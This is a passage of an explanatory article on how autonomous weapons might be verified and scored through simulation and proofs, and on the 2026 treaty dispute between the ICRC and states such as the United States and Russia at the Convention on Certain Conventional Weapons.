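The example is a scenario that Arkin's group had already used for the governor, with a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. Presumably one variant could move the taxi closer and another could fill it with passengers. "Test ports" in the simulation would record the weapon's sensor data, its interpretation of the context and its reasoning about whether to engage. These records would become evidence at the bottom of the graph.

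A model-checking proof would fit under ethical capability, among the verification documents, and would support claims about how the weapon reasons once it has its inputs. Unlike the proof, the simulations could also show how many civilians the weapon misclassifies as combatants, because a simulator contains the true status of everyone in the scene. These counts are only as good as the simulated images, and they depend on how many civilians the variants contain and whether any of those civilians carries a tripod.

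So far this is a plan. Arkin and colleagues label the graph "under development", report no score for any weapon, and do not give a formula for combining the three parts. The choice of formula will matter a great deal, because if a weapon behaves lawfully in 999 variants and bombs the hospital in one, its average score could look excellent, while a rule that takes the worst result would give it a zero. Percentages above the legal minimum are also hard to interpret, because although one weapon can harm 20% fewer civilians than another, it is unclear what being 20% more lawful would mean.

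### The dispute over a treaty

Arkin and colleagues say they aim to reduce civilian harm, and they see explicit, tested rules as a way to do so. The American government similarly argues in the White House memorandum that AI enables precise operations that spare civilians. On this view, banning a weapon that harms fewer civilians than the soldiers or cruder weapons it replaces would lead to more deaths.

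The ICRC does not accept that this comparison settles the matter. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and banning the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law blog from 3 December, argues again for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Part of this position is ethical and does not depend on error rates, so neither a proof nor a perfect classifier would answer the objection that no machine should decide to kill a person.

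The two sides disagree less about the usefulness of proofs than about the weapons. A treaty along the ICRC's lines would rule out many of the cases where a proof is least informative, such as the surveyor's, and its limits on area and duration are the kind of rule that proofs are most useful for checking. The drone over the village would still be a difficult case, because although it attacks trucks and not people, the trucks have drivers and there are civilians nearby.

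States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The Reuters article *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The conference ended with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but it did not settle whether those rules will be binding.

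Delegates spent most of the conference's last night on a few words. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an earlier draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and the final text says that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, writing in the newsletter of Lex International, which is critical of the outcome, concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement and evidence that diplomacy still works in a divided world.

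Both descriptions may be fair. The new talks have a deadline, but all 128 parties must agree, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text as easily in 2028 as in 2026. Some observers and former officers suggest a separate process without the consensus rule, which could produce a stricter treaty more quickly, though the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Russian and American lawyers would still judge their own countries' weapons by existing law.
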